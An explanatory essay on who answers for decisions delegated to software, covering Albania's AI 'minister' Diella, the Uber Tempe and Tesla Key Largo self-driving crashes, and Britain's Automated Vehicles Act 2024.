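# Accountability for decisions made by delegated autonomous systems

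## What is handed over when a decision is delegated

In delegation, a person or organisation, called the principal, hands a decision to another party, who then acts in the principal's place and within limits. Boards delegate to managers, patients to surgeons and parliaments to ministries, and a large body of law and custom settles who answers when the delegate decides badly. Organisations now also delegate to software, which steers cars, renews prescriptions, stops benefit payments, ranks defendants by risk, proposes military targets and spends money on a customer's behalf. A program cannot pay damages or go to prison, so someone else has to answer for what it does: the developer that built it, the deployer that put it to use, the official who approved it, or the operator who was watching when it went wrong.

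### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania became the first country to give a piece of software the title of government minister. Prime Minister Edi Rama, who had just won a fourth term, presented "Diella" (from the Albanian word for sun) as the cabinet member who would look after public procurement, the state's buying of goods and works. Corruption in procurement is an old problem in Albania and an obstacle to joining the European Union. Rama promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Diella had been a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online services portal, since January. The government's IT agency, AKSHI, had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

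The legal documents give Diella a more modest role than the announcement did. President Bajram Begaj signed two decrees. The first, on 12 September, appointed Rama, and its Article 2 also made the prime minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of Diella. The second, on 15 September, appointed sixteen ministers, and Diella is not on the list, which Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* gives in full. Euronews Albania and the Albanian Government's English page translate Rama's responsibility as being for a "Ministry" of Artificial Intelligence, while Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) has "Virtual Minister". In every version, only Rama receives any responsibility. In the speech to parliament that the Albanian Government published, he called Diella the Minister of State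 for Artificial Intelligence, but soon afterwards said that it came into the decree "as part of my responsibility".

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the provisions, arguing that the president had invented a ministerial structure unknown to the constitution. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court found it could not review the provisions in this kind of case because they concerned one named person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rule. The judges still described Diella as a platform for processing procurement data faster, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. They added that responsibility for anything an institution does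 through AI stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power.

The court's majority let the decrees stand largely because it found that they had done very little. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the ruling did not confirm the appointment as constitutional. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) summarises their view that a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that the government could not treat the title as a matter of image.

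No one has shown that Diella has decided a tender. A month after its appointment, DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and an IT specialist, Besmir Semanaj, told DW's reporter that Diella was "just a chatbot". In January 2026 the New York Times, as relayed by Radio Nacional's *NY Times për Diellën*, described a system that helped citizens apply for services online and would "soon" summarise bids. Almost a year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency, Reida Kashta, told the reporting network BIRN that the project was still in development and that the technical specifications were barely finished, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

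24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Diella had handled some 3 million interactions and 160,000 sealed documents, and that procurement was still a new task for it. That month Rama launched a centralised purchasing model. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reported that Diella is to keep a virtual file on each business, so that firms need not gather the same papers for every bid, and that AI is to analyse risk and prepare documents. A second system, "Gjoni", is also to work on a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reported Rama as saying that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand.

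### Authority and competence

Diella had its title for most of a year before officials finished specifying its job. This was possible because authority and competence have different sources. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and it comes from an act by someone entitled to perform it, such as a statute, appointment, contract or permission. Competence is how well a person or system performs a task, and it comes from training, design and practice. A retired judge may know the law better than their successor but still cannot sentence anyone, and a new finance minister can have the authority to sign a budget without the skill to understand it.

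The Albanian court held that using a technological tool cannot create, widen, transfer or replace a public power. Even software that picked the best bid every time would gain no right to award the contract.

People who want to give a system more authority usually cite its competence, such as fewer crashes, fewer missed diagnoses, or faster decisions. Such evidence is often a good reason for a legislature or regulator to grant the authority, but it does not determine who should grant it, what its limits should be, or who should answer for the remaining mistakes. A system that is right 99% of the time still makes 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and each mistake affects someone.

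### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Officials in Tirana have used the one word "responsibility" for at least three things, and ordinary speech does the same.

A person is morally responsible for an act or outcome when it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. Philosophers since Aristotle have usually required that the person had control over what they did and knew, or ought to have known, what they were doing. Delegating a decision to software can make both conditions harder to meet for everyone involved. Some philosophers therefore fear a "responsibility gap", in which someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame.

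Accountability is a duty owed to someone in particular. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An arrangement that lacks any of these parts is weaker than accountability. An agency that publishes its logs where no court, auditor or committee will examine them is transparent but not accountable. An inquiry that can question an official but has no power to act afterwards also falls short.

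On 18 September 2025, Rama gave up part of his speaking time in parliament to Diella, which appeared on the chamber's screens as a recorded video of an avatar in traditional dress. The avatar said, "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function." Members could judge Diella, but they could not question a recording or penalise it with a vote. They could question Rama, who was standing at the lectern, and in principle remove him from office, but they did not question him. DW describes shouting, banging on desks and an opposition walkout within minutes.

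Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm or accept punishment for it. A party can be liable without being to blame. Many legal systems make an employer pay for harm an employee causes at work, however careful the employer was, partly because the employer can afford to pay and can insure against the risk.

Suppose a courier glances at a phone and knocks down a cyclist. The courier is to blame, and the courier's firm pays the cyclist. The firm's transport manager, who was across town, has to explain to the licensing authority why dispatchers were messaging drivers on the road, and may lose the licence if the explanation is poor. This division seems normal because the rules for it existed before the accident. Where there are no such rules yet, people tend to look for one party to take the blame, pay the compensation and give the explanation, and they often settle on whoever was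 closest to the event.

### Who really decides

A person can hold the right to decide and have almost no influence on the decision. The standard treatment is *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, which defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over what is decided. A manager who always signs what a subordinate proposes still has formal authority but has lost real authority.

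In their model, a manager and a subordinate face several possible projects, some so bad that choosing at random is worse than doing nothing. The manager learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise that probability by putting in more effort. A manager who knows what the projects are worth picks the one they like best. A manager who doesn't know approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because their interests overlap enough to make this better than doing nothing. If neither knows, no project goes ahead. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E) × e. If the manager is busy (E = 0.1) and the subordinate is diligent (e = 0.9), the manager signs off on every project that goes ahead, but the subordinate makes the choice 81% of the time and the manager 10%. In the remaining 9% of cases, no project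 goes ahead.

The model also shows why a sensible manager makes little effort to become informed. Let B be what the manager gains from their own favourite project, and α the fraction of B that they gain from the subordinate's favourite. The manager's expected payoff, before the cost of effort, is E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B. Each unit increase in E therefore adds (1 − e × α) × B. That is 75% of B when e and α are both 0.5, and 19% when both are 0.9. The manager gains less from looking when the subordinate is better informed and when their interests are closer.

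When the subordinate is software, checking it becomes less useful as it improves, so a reviewer with other work to do will rationally check it less. Aghion and Tirole saw a benefit in handing over control, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. Software does not reduce its effort when a person overrules it, so this reason for leaving it alone does not apply. The manager in the model also knows α, the degree to which the subordinate's choices match what the manager wants, whereas a deployer may only have a guess. That guess is likely to be worst in unusual cases, where checking would be most useful.

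Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes matters worse. It goes beyond the rational saving of effort in the model, because people do it even when the evidence against the machine is in front of them. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, distinguishes two forms. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's advice although other instruments contradict it. Skitka and her colleagues gave students a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, those students missed it more often than students who had no aid. Adding a human reviewer to a system can therefore achieve much less than their separate abilities would suggest.

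### Three arrangements

Deployers share out decisions between people and software in many ways, but most are versions of three.

In one arrangement, the system advises by producing a score, a ranking or a draft, and a person decides. The person keeps formal authority, but how much real authority they keep depends on whether they look at anything besides the output. Diella would be an adviser if it summarised bids for a tender panel. That role fits another line from the parliamentary video, quoted in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025): "not here to replace people, but to help them".

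In another arrangement, the system acts under supervision, carrying out its own decisions while a person watches and can stop or override it. That power is useful only if the supervisor has the time, information and attention to use it. Rama's promise of a process that anyone can check by hand does not provide this kind of supervision. A losing bidder who reviews the file after the award may have grounds for a complaint, but could not have stopped the award.

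The system may also act alone within limits set beforehand, such as a spending cap, a list of medicines or a stretch of road. Nobody reviews individual decisions before they take effect. Engineers have begun to propose ways of writing such limits in machine-readable form. People decide what the limits are, and keep the power to narrow them or switch the system off.

Albania's stated aims conflict. It has not said clearly whether it wants tenders that no official can influence or an official who answers for the result, and it cannot have both. If the aim is to make tenders incorruptible, letting a human overrule the software is a weakness, because that person can take a bribe. But the Constitutional Court requires human oversight, which means keeping such a person. The government could narrow the conflict by recording every override and making the official justify it.

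### Six questions

Six questions are a better guide to who is responsible than an arrangement's name. Albania's answers to them show how much about responsibility an impressive title can leave unsettled.

- Who granted the authority? President Begaj, on the proposal of the winning party, gave the prime minister what the presidency called "a specific function", as Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reported. The software received nothing.
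- Within what limits? The contested provisions list no decision that Diella may take. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), two Albanian civil society organisations, found that the country's rules bearing on AI offered technical guidance without clear legal duties or any mechanism of oversight. The court has since asked for a clear legal framework and for the ability to suspend a system when someone may have tampered with its data.
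- Who could intervene? Rama, on paper, and AKSHI, which runs the system. A month after the appointment the government had published nothing about who supervised it day to day.
- Who had to explain? Rama, to parliament, for the system as a whole. For a single tender the court's principle points to whichever official holds the legal power to award it, but according to El País the government never named a person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. A bidder who lost would have to work out whom to ask.
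- Who paid? Nobody has had to pay for a decision, there having been none. The actor Anila Bisha is suing the government over its use of her face and voice for the avatar, as DW reported in February 2026.
- Who was punished? Nobody, over Diella. Prosecutors have charged AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, in a case about rigged tenders at the agency, and a court has yet to try the charges. El País reported no sign that anyone had used Diella itself in the alleged scheme.

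## Drivers who were meant to supervise: the Tempe and Key Largo crashes

Diella has not yet made a decision that hurt anyone, but software that drives cars has made several. Two of the resulting deaths, both in the United States, left unusually full records of who was held accountable. In both crashes, software steered while a person in the driver's seat kept a driver's legal duties, so both are cases of a system acting under supervision. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the driver was looking at a phone and was the only party prosecuted. In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, the driver was reaching for a phone, and a jury assigned the driver two thirds of the fault but still ordered the manufacturer, Tesla, to pay $243 million.

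### The last six seconds in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her at 39 mph. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using the car to test a self-driving system, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Arizona's governor had allowed such tests through an executive order. It required no application, but someone had to be able to direct the car if necessary. Uber itself limited the tests to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow.

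*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is based on the car's own data. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and it does not assign blame. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

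| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
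| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Every time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been. With no history, it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build up a little history, it treated her as travelling along the road, as vehicles and bicycles mostly do. Uber's engineers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians, so it could have predicted such a crossing only by tracking a pedestrian steadily. Uber's trainers, however, taught the human operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians doing so.

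At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked and the software registered an emergency, but it was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator heard no warning when it began. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and start to slow the car gently, as it did 0.2 seconds before impact.

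Uber had also capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could build at 5 metres per second cubed. Braking would therefore have taken 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its cap, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Even without the pause, the car would have slowed by less than 10 mph before it hit her.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off in self-driving mode. The two sets of radar were likely to interfere, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

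Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She had put it near the bottom of the centre console, and she was looking down in that direction for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet on which operators logged events, but its data showed no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash.

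The board determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

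### Why supervisors stop watching

Automation complacency is a decline in performance caused by monitoring an automated system too little. It is related to automation bias, but a complacent supervisor may not look at the machine's output at all. Research that the NTSB reviewed indicates that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so supervision tends to get worse as a system becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

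In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) gave people a simulated flight in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine. People whose automation was consistently reliable, or consistently unreliable, missed more of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring the engine was the only task, people caught the failures well. Supervision seems to break down mainly when something else competes for attention, which complicates the excuse that nobody can supervise an automated system.

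Vasquez and Uber both added to the demands on her attention. Until autumn 2017, Uber had sent out two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave one person both jobs so that the same staff could test more cars. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers seldom reviewed the footage, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible breach. These checks still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

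Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the managers had also been complacent and had dropped the second person because everything was going so well.

### One defendant

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because they had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She published little reasoning and recommended more expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

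The case went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. The local broadcaster ABC15 reported that the charge carried a minimum of one year in prison. According to Billeaud and Snow's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead in July 2023, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum.

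### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human in this kind of result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human in a highly automated system can similarly protect the technology, by bearing the moral and legal responsibility for a failure despite having only limited control. Her main examples were the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, she argued, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes and paid too little attention to the design of the systems that had confused them.

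The Tempe case ended the way Elish describes. The employee in the driver's seat got a criminal record, and nobody who had designed the braking, staffed the cars or neglected the camera footage was charged. Experiments on shared driving have similarly found that people blame the human more than the machine when both err.

Unlike a confused pilot, Vasquez had control over the car. She had only to look up and touch the brake, accelerator or steering wheel to switch the system off. Uber paid her to watch the road, had trained her for three weeks, and banned phones.

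The operator had no control over how much depended on her. She did not choose the one-second pause, disable Volvo's brakes or decide that operators would work alone. Even if Uber had caught and dismissed her a week earlier, the car would have been no better at recognising Herzberg, and judging by Uber's own records, another operator would probably have been looking at a phone at the wrong moment sooner or later. So Tempe is a good example of a moral crumple zone if the term covers an operator who was at fault and also bore most of the public blame for other people's decisions, but a poor one if the operator must have been unable to do better. The first reading seems more useful, since supervisors who fail have usually done something wrong.

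### Key Largo, 25 April 2019

George McGee bought his 2019 Tesla Model S with its most advanced driver-assistance package because he thought it would help on a 100-mile drive home from Boca Raton. He was the principal as well as the supervisor, because he was using the car for his own purposes and not testing it for anyone else.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the largely undisputed facts. McGee had switched on Autopilot, which steered the car within its lane and used cruise control to keep its distance from traffic. The cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that two-lane road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph. The dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake, though the car continued to steer. McGee then dropped his phone and bent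 down to find it.

The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision and gave only a visual alert. The Tesla ran through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

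Like Uber, Tesla had a record of its supervisor's inattention. A driver who ignored Autopilot's warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled the feature until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months of owning the car. He had already had one on the drive that ended in the crash and was one warning chime away from another.

### What the plaintiffs had to prove

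Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The case-summary publisher Quimbee lists three alleged design defects: a driver could cancel a strikeout immediately by shifting gear, Autopilot would run on roads for which Tesla had not designed it, and it neither warned McGee nor braked for the obstacles it detected. The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla failed to warn drivers adequately. Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that the owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but that the manual was on the car's touchscreen, where Judge Beth Bloom thought its warnings might be hard to find.

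The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Bloom dismissed the misrepresentation claim before trial. The defence law firm WSHB explains that Tesla did not owe the two victims the direct duty that such a claim requires, and there was no evidence that McGee had seen the video. Jurors still heard about Tesla's publicity. Bloom had let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, and Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary* predicted that this would bring into evidence statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, such as a claim that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

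Tesla argued that McGee had accepted responsibility, and his testimony supported this. He said he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that stopping at signs was his job, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. Tesla could also point out that he had overridden the speed limit by pressing the accelerator.

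McGee also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Because of this testimony, Bloom did not treat his admissions as settling the matter. A driver can know that he must supervise and still believe, after months of uneventful trips, that the car will catch what he misses. Tesla warned drivers to supervise, but the plaintiffs' best argument was that Autopilot's design encouraged this belief by letting McGee switch it back on after every strikeout.

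### How the jury divided the fault

Comparative fault lets a jury divide responsibility for a harm by percentage and reduce what each party owes to match. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides that share into $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

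McGee's 67% comes to about $86 million, which the plaintiffs cannot collect from Tesla. They had sued him separately and settled for an undisclosed sum, so they bear the loss if he paid less than $86 million. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that under most states' comparative fault rules a plaintiff with McGee's share of the fault would have recovered nothing. If the same defects had harmed McGee himself, Tesla might therefore have paid nothing, because he was supposed to be watching.

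Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that its warnings were extensive, and that she should not have let the jury hear about Musk's statements, other accidents or Tesla's handling of the crash data. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported.

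### The appeal

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July 2026 the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting it. They asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They argue that excessive punitive awards discourage useful innovation and that Bloom should have applied Florida's three-to-one cap, as 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reported.

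The cap on punitive damages depends on whether the court multiplies Tesla's share of the compensation or the full $129 million. The $200 million punitive award is about 4.7 times Tesla's share but only about 1.6 times the full amount. Tesla wants the court to multiply only the company's share, which would limit punitive damages to about $128 million. It also argues that constitutional due process limits them further, to an amount equal to that share.

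Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects more broadly that the jury should not have punished Tesla after finding the driver primarily responsible. This confuses the jury's division of responsibility for the losses with its judgment of how badly Tesla behaved, which is the basis for punitive damages. A company could be a minor cause of a crash and still have shown reckless disregard for life, the Florida standard that Tesla invoked and says its conduct did not meet. The objection is stronger when applied to the size of the award, since Tesla would pay almost five times as much in punitive damages as in compensation for a crash that the jury thought was mostly someone else's fault.

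The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee and that defects had led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A week later, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied to the innovation argument, saying that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In its November filing, Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal is still pending, so Tesla's punishment is not yet final.

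### Why Uber escaped and Tesla did not

The two companies faced different legal tests. To convict Uber, a prosecutor would have had to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. For a serious offence, Arizona law generally also requires proof that a company's directors or senior managers committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct, or that the company failed to perform a specific legal duty. Arizona had imposed very few duties on companies that tested self-driving cars with an operator aboard. It is hard to prove that a senior manager committed a crime when the poor decisions were spread among engineers and supervisors, whereas Vasquez's conduct was recorded on video.

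The plaintiffs in Florida had to show only that a defect in the car more likely than not helped cause their injuries. They did not have to prove that anyone at Tesla had a guilty mind, except to win punitive damages, for which Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct. The jury could also divide the fault, which a criminal court cannot do, and it assigned 33% to Tesla.

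Uber settled its civil liability early, so no jury judged its software. Vasquez was its employee, so it would probably have been liable for her negligence even if the software had been faultless. Tesla did not employ McGee, so the plaintiffs had to prove a defect, and Tesla had reason to think it could win. It reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. If it had accepted, no jury would have judged Autopilot in this case either.

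Uber had to answer to the NTSB, which could question the company and publish its findings but could not penalise it. Uber still made substantial changes before it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Arizona changed less, and when the NTSB reported in November 2019, another company could still test there as Uber had, with one operator and no application. Britain, by contrast, has since passed a law that gives the person in the driving seat immunity for much of what an authorised car does while driving itself.

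## A law that moves responsibility with the authority to drive: Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Vasquez and McGee were each still the legal driver while software steered. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* ends that arrangement in England, Wales and Scotland for cars that do not need a person to monitor them, and makes a company responsible for how such a car drives itself. The driver of a car that does need monitoring remains responsible, much as before.

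### The self-driving test

A car passes the "self-driving test" if its makers intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. Uber's test car and McGee's Tesla would have failed because they relied on someone watching. The test applies to particular places and conditions, so a car could pass for motorways and fail for city streets.

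Parliament left the meaning of "safely" to a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must prepare. The principles must be designed to make cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. British courts already use much the same standard to decide whether someone has driven carelessly.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft of the principles, set the standard at "equivalent" to careful drivers, not higher. Several respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low, given what the machines can do. The department replied that average drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so matching careful drivers would already make roads safer. It added that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the draft United Nations rules could delay the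 cars and their benefits. The industry body techUK agreed, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

The department is probably right about averages, but that claim will be hard to check. It rejected numerical targets, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, partly because British trials will be too small to give statistically meaningful results for some years. Officials will therefore judge the first cars on how they behave in tests and find out only later, from annual monitoring, whether the roads have become safer.

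When authorising a car, the transport secretary specifies the feature that drives it, how to switch that feature on and off, where and when it may operate, and whether it needs a person in the driving seat. Each authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company of good repute and sound finances with general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass the test. A public register names the company, so an injured person, unlike a losing bidder in Albania, can look up whom to ask.

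### The user-in-charge

Under the Act, a "user-in-charge" is a person in a position to control a car while its authorised feature is driving. Users-in-charge may stop watching the road, and they are not criminally liable for how the car is driven, including its signalling and lights.

A user-in-charge is still the driver for other purposes. A drunk or unlicensed user can be prosecuted, because the immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, a badly parked car that the user chose to leave, or a user who tampers with the equipment so that the feature runs where it should not. A user also commits an offence by switching the feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state. The Act does not mention phones, but ministers can use regulations to change or clarify how older traffic laws apply to users-in-charge.

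The car can end the arrangement by issuing a "transition demand", a signal that the user must take control within a set period. Suppose a user has fallen asleep in a moving car with a feature authorised for motorways.

| Moment | The user | The company |
|---|---|---|
| The car misses a temporary 50 mph sign and drives through roadworks at 65 | Immune | Answers for a "traffic infraction" |
| The car issues a transition demand | Immune until the period ends | Must have built a car that keeps driving safely and legally throughout the period |
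| The period ends and the user is still asleep | Loses immunity for what happens next, with one exception | Must have built a car that gives another alert and copes safely without a driver |
| The car collides with a van | Depends on whether the car coped as required | Faces sanctions if it did not |

A traffic infraction is anything the car does that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. This definition does not require proof of intent. The regulator can order the company to fix the problem, compensate other road users or pay a fine, and can suspend the authorisation.

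If the user had woken during the transition period and taken the wheel, they would have become an ordinary driver. They would still have had immunity for the results of what the car had already done, as long as they then drove as well as a careful and competent driver would.

If the car slows to a stop in its lane, as its authorisation requires, and a van runs into it, prosecutors can charge the user. They would still have to prove an offence such as careless driving, and because they could not treat the car's behaviour as the user's own, their case would have to rest on the user's failure to take over. If the car instead carries on at 65 mph and hits the van, it has not dealt safely with the lack of a driver, so the user remains immune. The user only has to produce enough evidence to raise this point, and prosecutors then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

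### Who pays the van driver

Six years earlier, Parliament had settled who pays victims in the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If an automated car wholly or partly causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures, who do not have to prove that anybody was at fault. The user can claim too, but the insurer pays them less if their own carelessness contributed. If a court found a sleeping user 40% responsible for injuries worth £100,000, the insurer would pay £60,000. The user gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it should not have.

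Insurance policies may exclude the owner's own injuries if the owner skipped a software update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay a stranger hurt in the same crash, but can then recover the money from the owner.

After paying, the insurer can claim against anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. It must prove that liability under the ordinary law of negligence or defective products, so it still has to argue about what was wrong with the software. In Florida the victims had to do this themselves, whereas in Britain the van driver would already have been paid and the dispute over who bears the cost would be between two companies. But if insurers find these claims too expensive to pursue, motorists will cover the cost through their premiums and manufacturers will pay nothing.

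### Cars with nobody in charge

Passengers in a robotaxi cannot take over, so none of them is a user-in-charge. The Act requires a licensed operator to oversee these journeys and to detect and deal with problems. The same company may be both operator and self-driving entity, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). Using a car on the road with neither a driver nor a licensed operator is a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

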